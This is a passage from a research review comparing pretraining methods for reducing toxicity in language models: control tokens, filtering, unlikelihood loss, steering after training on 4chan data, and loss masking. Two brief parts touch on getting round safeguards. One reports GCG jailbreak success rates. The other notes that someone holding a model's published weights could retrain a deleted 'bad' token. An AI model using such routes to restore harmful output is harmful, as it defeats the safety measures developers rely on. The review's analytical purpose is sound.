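|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | Yes | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.7 |
| Cleanest group only | Yes | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.9 |
| Cleanest group only | No | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.2 |

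The second version wrote the least toxic text, but its language was less varied. Its share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfit to a small set of texts, which fits the idea that the other groups supply useful variety.

The third row is harder to interpret. A token that never varies carries no information about quality, so something other than the label must explain why one of the two filtered versions did better than the full method and the other did worse. The model writes its own training text, so small early differences can grow from round to round. The experiment is weak evidence on whether tags beat a filter when both start from the same fixed corpus.

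Combining tags with penalties can work better than using either alone. When the goal was to reduce repetition, human judges gave an average overall rating of 2.77 to Quark, which uses tags, 3.00 to unlikelihood training, which uses penalties, and 3.87 to the combination.

### Learning which labels to trust

A tag could also change how much the model learns from the text that follows it, including facts it will later use without the tag. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, on questions about famous people, with each person's name replaced by a random alias. The training text also contained definitions made of a tag, an alias and a name, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra.

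The tags were two random strings attached to definitions of aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the training questions, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen", while definitions with the other tag never matched. In a second stage, the model saw new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about the new aliases. It then answered questions about these aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

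The model had predicted the definitions equally well under both tags, so it wasn't simply learning one kind of text better than the other. Ordinary training in the first stage had changed what the model later learned from a statement, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. When they made the tags uninformative, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When a tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied on it even for definitions that contradicted the training answers.

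The effect was small. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, but it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training aligns the updates from reliable definitions with those from the matching questions. They measured some alignment but don't consider the explanation settled. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that it learned to trust the reliable tag. This anomaly disappeared when they merged the two training stages.

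The finding doesn't carry over directly to toxicity. The unreliable tag preceded claims that other training text contradicted, so the model could learn to discount them. Nothing in a corpus contradicts an insult in that way, so a "bad" token may not make the model learn less from it.

### Web addresses as labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed synthetic biographies with unrelated text and found that a special token in front of the biographies helped a model memorise them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled ordinary web documents in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training and omits it for the last 10 per cent, so that the model also works without it. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' method, MeCo doesn't train the model to predict the label.

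A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training reached 55.7 per cent on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same 56.7 per cent, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents, whatever the groups are called. This result is some evidence that labels help a model learn from a mixed corpus as a whole, which the Bayes argument leaves open. It doesn't show that the model relies on some sites more than others. Gao and colleagues offer that as one hypothesis, alongside the simpler one that labels help the model organise its training text.

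They repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test on unprompted samples. Starting each sample with the address of English Wikipedia made harmful output several times less likely than starting with no address. The same address lowered the ordinary model's toxicity score too, though by less. So some of the effect comes from a hint that any web-trained model can use, and the rest from MeCo's training.

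Wikipedia differs from other websites in subject and style as well as in politeness. Text in its style rarely calls for insults, so the test can't separate avoiding toxicity from changing the topic. Gao and colleagues also didn't train a model on a corpus without toxic text for comparison.

### The label as a switch

A model that has learned good and bad text as separate distributions can produce either. Insults make up 20 per cent of the corpus of 1,000 sentences, but none of the sentences that follow the "good" token and all of those that follow the "bad" token. A model trained on filtered text learns only the distribution of good text.

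Leaving out the tag doesn't make the model safe. Without a tag, an ideal model reproduces the mix of text in the whole corpus, so it writes insults 20 per cent of the time. An abusive opening makes insults more likely. If the opening is ten times as common in bad text as in good, then by Bayes' rule the odds of bad text rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 per cent.

Source labels also work as control tokens. Gao and colleagues tested their model on common-sense questions, putting one of two real web addresses before each question. The model answered 60.9 per cent correctly with the address of a children's trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The addresses had this effect even though the last tenth of training did not include any.

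A company that runs a model on its own servers can insert the "good" token itself and stop users from entering the "bad" one. It loses that control once it publishes the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues propose erasing the vectors that represent the bad tokens before release, but acknowledge that this would only make bad output less likely. The rest of the network still holds what it learned about toxic text, so someone with a few toxic examples could probably train a replacement vector without changing any other parameter.

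## Marked, filtered and untouched text compared in pretraining

If a "good" label marks the same text that a filter keeps, models trained with either method should write about equally little toxic text. Korbak and colleagues compared the two methods, along with the unlikelihood loss, by pretraining a small network from scratch with each. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, compared marking and filtering in models up to 67 times as large. In both experiments, the model trained on marked text wrote the least toxic text when prompted with the "good" label. However, the label marked cleaner text than the filter let through, so neither experiment settles which method is better.

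### Six versions of one small model

Each of Korbak and colleagues' models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Earlier research on scaling suggests that this is the most efficient amount of text for a network of that size. They ran the experiment on three kinds of unwanted text:

| Task | Training text | What counts as bad | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
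| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open text collection | Rude, hateful or threatening sentences | Detoxify |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details | Scrubadub, which matches patterns and recognises names |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files | Breaches of PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle, a rule checker |

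For each task they compared ordinary training with filtering, control tokens, the unlikelihood loss and two methods from reinforcement learning. The simpler method, reward-weighted regression, applies the ordinary loss to every sentence but gives worse sentences less weight. For toxicity the weight was e⁻ˢ, where s is the Detoxify score, so a sentence with the worst score, 1, still counted 37 per cent as much as a perfectly clean one. The model therefore still learns to write insults, but more slowly. In advantage-weighted regression, the network also predicts each sentence's score, and a sentence gains weight if it is cleaner than predicted.

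Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. They chose the remaining settings, such as the filter's threshold, based on how toxic the model's samples were and how closely the model resembled GPT-3. They report the same two measures as their main results, so each method appears at its best.

### Which models wrote the least unwanted text

Unprompted samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with control tokens, about a thirteenth as high. The model trained with control tokens also produced the fewest samples with high scores.

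Korbak and colleagues plot the other methods' scores in a graph and describe their order. Filtering came second on toxicity. The unlikelihood loss also reduced toxicity a good deal and did best with adversarial prompts. The two weighted methods helped only slightly. Tags again did best on personal information, but filtering produced the fewest code style violations. The unlikelihood loss made little difference on either task.

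On code, deleting the bad files worked better than tagging the bad lines, even though the labels were accurate. The labels came from pycodestyle, which applies fixed rules and so makes none of the misjudgements that a toxicity classifier makes. This is only one task, though, and a line of code can break the rules because of the lines before it, whereas an insult depends less often on the text before it.

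Toxicity was still falling with both tags and filtering when training ended at 3.32 billion tokens, so the gap between them may be different after a longer run.

### What each method cost in ability

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues took 4,096 texts written by GPT-3, compared each text's probability under GPT-3 with its probability under the small model, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio. A lower average means the small model is closer to GPT-3. On the toxicity task, the tagged model was the least toxic and the closest to GPT-3 of the five alternatives to ordinary training. On the personal information and code tasks, the filtered model was further from GPT-3 than the model trained by any other method.

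This measure is biased against all five alternatives. GPT-3 learned from web text in the ordinary way and sometimes writes insults, so a model that avoids them differs more from GPT-3 without being less able. On code, where the models were compared with OpenAI's Codex, the measure gave the opposite result to a direct test. The filtered model was the furthest from Codex, but it was the only alternative to match ordinary training on programming problems when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

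Another test, LAMBADA, measures how accurately a model predicts the last word of a passage. The tagged model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Most of the other methods reduced accuracy, especially on the toxicity task, where the model trained with the unlikelihood loss did very badly.

The threshold for the penalty probably explains much of that failure. Korbak and colleagues penalised every sentence with a Detoxify score above 0.00078. Their filter rejected documents whose average score exceeded the same threshold, which was about three quarters of them. Each rejected document must have had at least one sentence above the threshold, so at least three quarters of the documents contained a penalised sentence. Most of those sentences must have been harmless, since a score of 0.001 is nowhere near toxic. The penalty also lowered the probability of every word in them, including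 the ordinary words that LAMBADA tests. Penalising only clearly toxic sentences might have done much less damage.

They also fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. These are the average scores:

| Pretraining method | Models from the toxicity task | Models from the personal information task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Control tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
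| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the toxicity model had learned very little from reward-weighted regression that was useful for these tasks. The gap of 0.4 between tags and filtering on toxicity is smaller than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and Korbak and colleagues didn't measure how much a second pretraining run would change the scores.

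Their filtered model lost only about one point on GLUE, which doesn't fit well with their claim that filtering severely handicaps a model. They cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) for that claim and give it as one reason for keeping toxic text. The filtered model's loss of accuracy on LAMBADA is better evidence for it.

Tags, and to some extent filtering, reduced the variety of words across samples. The unlikelihood loss kept that variety but slightly increased repetition within each sample, even though Welleck and colleagues had invented it to prevent repetition. None of the methods reduced the text to a few stock phrases.

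### Why the lead over filtering is hard to interpret

Korbak and colleagues told readers on the online forum LessWrong that only about 5 per cent of sentences got the "good" token. The filter kept the best 25 per cent of documents. The Bayes argument predicts a tie only if both methods use the same standard, but the tagged model was imitating a cleaner selection of text than the filter kept.

The difference in standards probably isn't the whole explanation. Documents that passed the filter had an average score below 0.00078, and a model that imitated them perfectly should have scored about the same. The filtered model scored higher than the tagged model's 0.0011, so its text was more toxic than its training data. The tagged model's text was also more toxic than the "good" sentences it was meant to imitate, which all scored below about 0.00056. Detoxify scored the samples whole but the training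 text sentence by sentence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that toxicity depends on how well a small model learns to imitate its target text, as well as on how clean that text is.

The 5 per cent figure also affects what the experiment can show about learning from bad text. If 95 per cent of sentences are labelled "bad", most of them are ordinary prose, and the model learns most of its grammar and facts from them. The tagged model's good results are therefore evidence that a model can learn language from one set of sentences and write in the style of a much smaller set, but only weak evidence that reading insults helped it avoid writing them. In the same discussion, Korbak and colleagues said models given the "bad" token tended to write toxic text, but added that they hadn't systematically compared the model's abilities under the two tokens.

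The filtered model was also trained four times on about 830 million tokens, while the tagged model was trained once on 3.32 billion. A fairer test would replace the deleted documents with new clean ones.

Detoxify was both labeller and grader for both methods, but this may have favoured the tagged model. That model trained on Detoxify's label for each sentence and learned to predict it, while the filtered model only saw documents that had passed. The tagged model therefore had more opportunity to learn the classifier's quirks, and some of its lead may come from that. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used a separate classifier to filter the text that models wrote, so that Perspective didn't both filter and grade it, but used Perspective's own scores to filter the training text.

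The models were also very small. Korbak and colleagues told a reader who asked that they weren't sure the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. They saw weak evidence that the results would hold, because toxicity kept falling as the amount of training text grew.

### Larger models and a filter that replaces what it removes

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. The longest runs used 150 million samples, or roughly 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used.

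They put plain English labels at the start of samples, such as "This is a toxic post" for a sample that scored 0.5 or more and "This is a non-toxic post" for one that scored below 0.1. They labelled 90 per cent of the samples in each of these two groups and no others, which left about 65 per cent of the corpus unlabelled.

The filter removed the 4.14 per cent of samples that scored 0.5 or more and replaced them with new non-toxic samples, so the filtered model didn't have to repeat training text to make up for the removed samples. Both methods worked on units of text of the same size.

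They tested the models on about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the toxicity probability, again over 25 attempts per prompt, for the models trained on 150 million samples.

| Parameters | Untouched text | Filtered text | Marked text, no label in prompt | Marked text, "non-toxic" label in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
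| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Filtering worked better than marking at every size when the prompt had no label. When the prompt included the label, the marked model's rate was less than half the filtered model's. Most of the benefit of marking therefore depends on including the label in the prompt.

Even without the label, the marked model did slightly better than the untouched one, perhaps because of how the labels were distributed. About 4% of samples in the corpus were toxic, but most of these were labelled, so only about 0.6% of the unlabelled samples were toxic. A model could learn from this that unlabelled text is unlikely to be very toxic.

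The standards differed here too. The "non-toxic" label went only to samples from the cleanest third of the corpus, while the filter let through everything below 0.5. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried stricter filters on their smallest model, trained on 96 million samples:

| Training text | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.36 |
| Filtered at 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Filtered at 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Filtered at 0.35 | 0.23 |
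| Marked, with the "non-toxic" label in the prompt | 0.15 |

Each stricter filter closed part of the gap. The strictest was set at 0.35, because it would have been hard to find enough clean text to replace what a stricter one removed. The Bayes argument implies a filter at 0.1, to match the label. A model trained with that filter might well have come close to the marked model, but the filter would have removed about two thirds of the corpus. With labels, a developer can set a very strict standard for what the model writes and still train it on all the text, which is a practical advantage.

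The experiment also didn't test the label on the other models. "This is a non-toxic post" is an ordinary sentence, and a model that had never seen it used as a label might still write more politely after it. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when Wikipedia's address lowered the toxicity of a model trained without addresses. The same sentence might have lowered the filtered model's rate too, and we can't tell how much of the difference would have remained. Perspective both labelled the text and graded the output, a weakness the experiment shares with Korbak and colleagues' work.

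### Ability when the filtered text is topped up

Filtering barely reduced the general ability of Prabhumoye and colleagues' models. At 8.3 billion parameters, the model averaged 64.9 per cent accuracy on five language benchmarks when trained on untouched text, 64.8 per cent on filtered text and 65.3 per cent on marked text.

The filtered model also recognised offensive text about as well as the marked one. On four tasks such as spotting insults and lewd language, where guessing would score 50, the untouched model scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the marked one 61.7. The filtered model may have done this well despite seeing less toxic text in training because the filter let through plenty of moderately rude text and every prompt contained 32 labelled examples to learn from.

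Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained a small model on data from a cruder filter, which deleted 2.5 per cent of whole documents without replacing them. Compared with its own untouched baseline, the model's toxicity probability fell by only 4.6 per cent, whereas filtering and replacing 2,000-token samples had lowered it by 16 per cent in a model of the same size. The cruder filter also lowered scores for recognising offensive text by 8 per cent and benchmark accuracy by 1 per cent. Korbak and colleagues' filter also worked on whole documents and added no new text, so a better filter might have reduced the tagged model's lead.

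In their work with web addresses, Gao and colleagues compared labels with filtering, but only on ability. A model trained without addresses on the top 70 per cent of documents from a larger pool, as ranked by a quality classifier, averaged 56.0 per cent on their benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for training with addresses. The corpus had already been filtered with the same classifier, so filtering again had less to improve, and each figure comes from a single run. Gao and colleagues don't claim that labels are better than filtering in general. Their labels identified websites, not toxicity, so the result doesn't replicate Korbak and colleagues' experiment.

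### How much of the text needs a label

Prabhumoye and colleagues also varied the share of clean samples that had the "non-toxic" label. The toxicity probabilities below were measured using prompts that included the label, after training on 150 million samples.

| Share of clean samples labelled | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
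| 90% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With 11 per cent labelled, the label appeared on less than 4 per cent of the whole corpus, but the larger model still learned most of what it could from it. When the label was "toxicity:" followed by a number, using two fixed numbers cut the toxicity probability by 36 per cent, while using the real score to two decimal places cut it by 7 per cent. This may be because exact scores spread the same examples over dozens of labels, leaving the model fewer examples of each.

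Google also used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a large model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention it as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data, which fits the pattern in the table, but they give no figures. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that reviews how other developers prepared their data, reports that Google identified the toxic text with Perspective. The review found no details on what threshold Google used, whether it scored sentences or whole documents, or whether it removed any toxic text. PaLM 2 is evidence that a major developer found the method practical at scale, but these accounts don't show how its tagged model would have compared with a filtered one.

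## What exposure to toxic text adds, apart from the label

Unlike training on filtered text, training on tagged text exposes the model to both toxic text and its labels. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train models on unlabeled toxic text. Some have varied the amount of toxic text in the corpus, and others have kept the text but changed what the model learns from it.

### Filtering and the ability to recognise toxicity

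In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. One was C4, a collection of English web pages from 2019. For the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

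They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts, among other prompts. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model to identify offensive or hateful text and averaging the results over four test sets. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions on unrelated subjects. The last two columns show the change from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
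|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | 49.6 | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | – | – |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output but also most reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of examples written to fool classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's last round, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary set of offensive posts. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. On the other corpus, the Pile, the same threshold reduced recognition by only 2.7 per cent.

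It is less clear that the missing toxic text caused the loss. The strictest filter also removed 39 per cent of the training data, and the documents that Perspective rated as toxic were about two and a half times as long as the average C4 document. In the Pile, books were the most toxic source and also among the best written. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-edited prose, which could affect results on any test.

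The inverse filter avoids some of this, because it improved recognition while removing data. However, it hardly changed the model's exposure to toxic text. Removing the cleanest 8 per cent of C4 raised the share scoring above 0.5 from about 24 per cent to only 26 per cent. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, so the removed pages may have been poor training material. Longpre and colleagues also found that a filter for writing quality improved recognition by about 2 per cent, although high-quality and low-quality documents were about equally toxic. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

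They nevertheless advised developers to prioritize toxicity recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards. This advice assumes that later methods work at least as well on a model trained on more toxic text.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They used the open Olmo design to pretrain models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with unlabelled posts from 4chan. The amount of C4 stayed the same while 4chan's share of the corpus rose from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5, so the whole corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

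They expected toxic text to help because of how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in its internal state. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

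Each v is a vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.5 with the direction for human anatomy. Subtracting two units of toxicity from the model's internal state would then also subtract one unit of anatomy, and the model might get worse at discussing medicine.

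With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this gives 0.43. Li and colleagues trained a toy network of that size on sequences from three artificial sources, one rarer than the others. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest. As they added data from that source, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. They infer that a model trained on filtered text represents toxicity along directions it already uses for more common concepts, and that more toxic text would give toxicity a more separate direction.

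To check this in the language models, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head, a unit that carries information between tokens. Each probe classified statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. Probes on the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the model trained on C4 alone, and more of them reached high accuracy.

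This supports the claim that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't measure entanglement, because a probe can detect toxicity accurately from a direction that overlaps with other features. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 11 toxic ones for the model trained on 4chan text, compared with 6 for the other. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", which suggests its direction may partly encode which group a text is about.

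### More toxic before steering, less toxic after it

Before any correction, the models became more toxic as 4chan's share rose to 20 per cent. Li and colleagues then steered them with inference-time intervention, which shifts the output of chosen attention heads along a fixed direction while the model writes. They shifted 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. As a simpler alternative, they prompted the models to be respectful and unbiased.

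The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on data that was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100, and perplexity is calculated from the reported loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
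| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

With every correction, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the model trained without it. But strong steering raised perplexity by 84 per cent in the model with 4chan and by 32 per cent in the model without it. A less entangled direction should have made steering less damaging, unless the same setting pushed the 4chan model further.

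Comparing models with similar perplexity is therefore fairer. On ToxiGen, the model with 4chan is still far less toxic, scoring 8.2 with medium steering while the C4 model scores 19.8 with strong steering. At the same steering strengths, they score 14.3 and 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, so the 4chan model has no advantage. It has one on that benchmark only with gentler steering, where both models score about 20 but the 4chan model has a perplexity of 14.2 and the C4 model 15.2. If the steering directions came from the ToxiGen probes, that could explain why the gain is larger on ToxiGen.

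Steered toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the corpus. It rose with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. But when Li and colleagues asked the models whether statements were toxic, accuracy kept improving as 4chan's share increased. Better recognition of toxicity therefore can't be the whole reason that steering works. The probes don't settle why it works either, because Li and colleagues used them to compare C4 alone with the 25 per cent mixture, well above the share at which steering worked best.

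DPO, the preference method described earlier, gave a similar result without steering. After DPO, the C4 model scored 29.7 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 13.0 for the model with 10 per cent 4chan and 16.0 for the one with 20 per cent. Perplexity barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, 10 per cent 4chan lowered toxicity only from 28.0 to 25.8. The DPO result is important because it doesn't depend on finding a good steering direction, and because developers use preference methods on most assistants.

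The toxic text had little effect on general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. With the same number of training tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan text to 32.8 per cent with a 20 per cent share, then fell to 31.4 per cent. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52 per cent.

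Li and colleagues also attacked four models with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of requests for the C4 model and 82 per cent for the one with 4chan. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The gap between the steered models is only 15 of 200 requests, which could be chance. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports better robustness from the opposite approach, which estimates each training example's influence to find toxic data and suppresses its effect during training.

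### Exposure compared with labels

Li and colleagues also trained models with the English labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues used. With the "non-toxic" label in the prompt, the labelled model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, at a perplexity of 15.3. The model with 10 per cent 4chan data and weak steering did better on all three measures.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the label brought almost no improvement over the ordinary C4 model's 31.2, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues had more than halved the toxicity probability with it. If Li and colleagues labelled only C4, there may have been too little toxic text for the label to have much effect. They also don't report results for labelled and unlabelled versions of each 4chan mixture. Their comparison is therefore between labels and a combination of more toxic text and steering, so we can't tell whether labels would have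 improved the 4chan models too.

Posts on 4chan differ from typical web pages in slang, length and back-and-forth form as well as in toxicity, and the design doesn't separate these effects either. A control model trained on polite forum posts would show whether the toxic content mattered. Wang and colleagues included such a control in their work on loss masking.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

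Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier gives each token xᵢ a risk label lᵢ, which is 1 for risky tokens and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

L = −Σ [ lᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The second term is ordinary training on the safe tokens. For risky tokens, the developer chooses f, which is 0 in the masked version and the unlikelihood penalty, log(1 − p), in the other. The risk labels only determine which term of the loss applies to each token and are not part of the model's input.

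Suppose a thread contains "You are an idiot" followed by "Please keep this civil". In the masked version, the model learns to predict only the reply, with the insult as context. Training can therefore improve how the model represents the insult, as long as this helps it predict the reply.

Wang and colleagues started from an almost finished version of OLMo 1B and trained it on 4 billion more tokens. They replaced about 5 per cent of this text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, the model's original corpus. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into three groups, which each model treated differently:

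| Model | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Filtered | Ordinary training | Left out | Left out |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training |
| SLUNG, masked | Ordinary training | No loss | No loss |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | Ordinary training | Ordinary training | Penalty |

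They trained each new model three times. To measure toxic output, they scored one continuation for each of 2,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, generated by always taking the model's most probable next token. To measure recognition, they trained probes on the model's last layer to find toxic comments in a separate dataset of online comments.

The original OLMo generated the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Training it on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve its recognition, which is good evidence that toxic content matters, not just forum style. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but made the model considerably more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the ordinarily trained model and generated much less toxic text. They kept this advantage after fine-tuning on 150,000 examples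 of instructions and answers.

Testing only the single most probable continuation, rather than the usual 25 random ones, probably understates the risk. The result is also limited because the experiment started from a nearly finished model whose earlier training text had been imperfectly filtered. It therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if all the toxic text in its training had been masked. Wang and colleagues name training from scratch as future work.

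Exposure may matter less for subjects that have their own vocabulary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, and probes on the filtered models still identified medical words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model. They suggest that a model can easily spot words it never trained on, whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way.

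### What the mask and the penalty cost

None of the methods made OLMo noticeably worse at predicting its usual training text, where perplexity stayed between 10.82 and 10.83. On harmless Reddit text, the differences were larger:

| Model | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 18.78 |
| Filtered | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | 17.41 |
| SLUNG, masked | 17.14 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 17.91 |

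The masked model did as well as the filtered one. The penalty made the model worse at polite Reddit comments, although it applied to less than a third as many tokens as the mask. Wang and colleagues suspect the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. They had also tried penalising the possibly toxic sentences, but this slightly degraded the model, so they went back to ordinary training on them. If a harmless sentence is masked by mistake, the model just isn't trained to predict it.

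In shorter runs of 1 billion tokens, the amount of toxic Reddit text ranged from 20 to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the masked model and the ordinarily trained one. It also increased the masked model's toxic output, though much less than with ordinary training. Each test was run only once.

A second experiment shows how much a model can learn about something it hasn't learned to write. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on answers about fictional authors and treated the authors' names as risky tokens.

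| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. After masked training, the model usually wrote "he" or "she", although the training hadn't penalised names. It had clearly connected the facts with the authors, but it gave fewer correct answers than the model with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on answers with the names deleted, a comparison that would show how much the names in the context helped.

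### A visible label changes how the model reads

A mask changes what the model learns to write, while a tag can also change how the model reads. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, compared the two using wrong words instead of toxic ones. They replaced about a tenth of the words in the training text with plausible substitutes that a small language model chose based on the preceding words. They then measured how much worse the trained model predicted clean text.

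Each wrong word could do damage both as a target the model learned to predict and as context for predicting later words. Separating the two effects showed that the wrong words did more damage as context. Removing the loss at those words undid none of the damage in SmolLM2, a small open model, and made GPT-2 slightly worse. Adding a visible flag to them undid about 40 per cent of the damage in both models, even though the models were still trained to predict them. During testing, every word carried the flag for reliable text, much as a tagged model writes after the "good" token.

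The models with and without the flag had read the same words and trained on the same predictions, so the gain must come from the flag. These experiments separate label from exposure most clearly here, but the result may not carry over to insults. The model benefits from discounting a wrong word because it misleads the model about what comes next, whereas an insult often helps to predict the reply. SLUNG depends on this, since a masked model learns to recognise toxicity through the influence of earlier words on later predictions, which Yuan and colleagues wanted to reduce.

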